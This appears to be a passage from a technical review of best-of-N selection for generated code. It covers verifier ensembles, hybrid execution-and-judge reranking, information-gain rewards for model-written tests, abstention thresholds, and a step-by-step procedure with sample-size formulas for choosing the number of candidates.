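Combining several verifiers doesn't correct an error that they all share. Suppose three verifiers learned from tests for `longest` that never included a tie, and all of them give candidate 2 a score of 0.9. The average is also 0.9, and using the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement doesn't help because the verifiers agree. Verifiers built from different base models and trained on different tests would probably share fewer errors, though they might still misread an ambiguous task in the same way.

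Running an ensemble of k similar verifiers takes about k times as much compute as running one. Averaging the scores of the thirteen reward models in PPE would be an easy first test on code because those scores already exist, but Gui and colleagues don't report this average.

### Combining a learned score with execution

Tests and learned judges often make different kinds of mistakes. A set of tests misses the same behaviour every time, while a language model may give different verdicts on two programs that behave identically. In *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) combine tests and learned judges for Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits.

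In the EAHC system, one model writes tests from the task description alone, and another judges each program without seeing the test results. Programs with identical test results form a group and share one judge score. EAHC then ranks the groups by a weighted combination of test passes and judge confidence.

With ten candidates from each of nine generators, EAHC raised average accuracy from 54.0 percent for a single greedy program to 65.1 percent on one benchmark, and from 53.2 to 68.3 percent on another. On both, this closed a little over 60 percent of the gap to an oracle that picks a correct candidate whenever there is one. EAHC beat the next best selector, CodeT with tests written by GPT-5, by 5.9 and 5.0 points. The tests and the judge both improved selection, but showing the judge the test results made selection worse because the judge relied too heavily on them.

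If the tests for `longest` contain no tie, candidates 1 and 2 fall into the same group and share a score, so the judge's score can't favour candidate 1 even if the judge detected the bug in candidate 2. The benchmarks are small, with 156 and 56 problems, and ten candidates are too few to show whether a hybrid score prevents a decline at large N.

### New tests and harder training examples

Ma and colleagues trained their verifier to find inputs that separate two programs, giving priority to pairs that differ on very few inputs. Candidates that share a mistake can still outvote the others on the correct output, so for a few important tasks a person could supply it instead. A person can say in a few seconds what `longest` should return for `['xx', 'yy']`, and the answer rules out candidate 2. This doesn't help if all the high-scoring programs make the same mistake, because then no input separates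 them.

Training can also discourage a model from writing tests that favour wrong programs. Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, train one model, CoVer, to write both programs and tests. During training, they run each new test on 16 programs whose quality they know from trusted tests. The reward is the mutual information between the test's results and the programs' quality, or how much one can learn about quality from the results. The reward is zero unless better programs pass the test more often than worse ones.

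Suppose half the programs are correct. A test that every program passes scores zero, and a test that only the correct programs pass gets the maximum score. A test that only the wrong programs pass is as informative as the second test, but it also scores zero because selecting programs that pass it would mean choosing wrong ones.

Nunez and Najafirad also remove redundant tests. A set of $k$ tests with an average correlation of $\rho$ is worth about $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ independent tests, so 16 tests with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two. Using CoVer inside CodeT added 3.5 points. Some of that gain may come from better programs, since training also raised CoVer's single-sample accuracy by 5.8 points.

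A developer can apply the same idea to a reward model by running best-of-N selection on training tasks, collecting the wrong programs that win, pairing them with correct programs for the same tasks, and retraining the model on these pairs. This targets the errors that selection finds, whereas random wrong programs are often too easy to reject. The small gains from Top Pass, which concentrates its training loss on high-scoring wrong programs, suggest that this method could help. But the method requires reliable tests, and the retrained model may have new errors, so the developer needs to check it on fresh tasks.

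### Returning nothing

A system can abstain, returning no program when even the best candidate looks doubtful. In the Speculyzer experiments, abstaining avoided wrong answers but also withheld some correct ones.

A threshold that works for a small pool may be too low for a large one, because the highest score tends to rise with N. Suppose 1 percent of wrong programs score above the threshold. On a task with no correct candidate, a system with 8 candidates returns a wrong program 8 percent of the time, and one with 64 candidates does so 47 percent of the time. A developer should therefore set the threshold using pools of the size the system will use.

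### Choosing N for a new kind of coding task

Suppose a team wants to use best-of-N selection for a new kind of coding task and can afford up to 64 candidates.

1. Collect 500 tasks that resemble the intended work and have strong tests. Draw 64 programs for each with the generator and temperature that the system will use, and run the tests on all 32,000.
2. Score the programs with the verifier. Use the formula for a fixed ranking to calculate selected accuracy at every N from 1 to 64, and plot it with random choice and the oracle.
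3. Split the tasks into two halves, keeping tasks from the same project together. Find the best N on one half. Suppose accuracy there is 50 percent at N = 1, 61 percent at 16 and 56 percent at 64, so the best choice is 16.
4. Compare N = 16 with N = 64 on the other half, then swap the halves and repeat. If the gain holds up, use the cap. If N = 1 does best, stop using the verifier. If accuracy is still rising at 64, use 64 but go no further without a new test.
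5. If wrong programs are costly, set an abstention threshold at the chosen N on some of the tasks and check it on the rest.

The number of labelled tasks depends on how small a difference matters. If two values of N lead to different outcomes on a share D of tasks, measuring the difference in accuracy to within ±h with 95 percent confidence takes roughly

$$n \approx \frac{3.84\,D}{h^2}$$

tasks. With D = 0.2, that is 480 tasks for ±4 points and 1,920 for ±2. The 507 MBPP+ tasks in the study by Gui and colleagues gave intervals of about ±4 points for the gain from a cap. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real 4-point loss, the team would need about 980 tasks.

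With 500 tasks, the procedure can easily miss a loss of 2 points. It can also miss severe harm to a small group of tasks, since a 40-point fall on 5 percent of the tasks lowers the average by only 2 points. If a wrong program passes the team's tests, the procedure counts it as a success. The results apply only to the generator and verifier the team tested, so changing either one requires measuring again.
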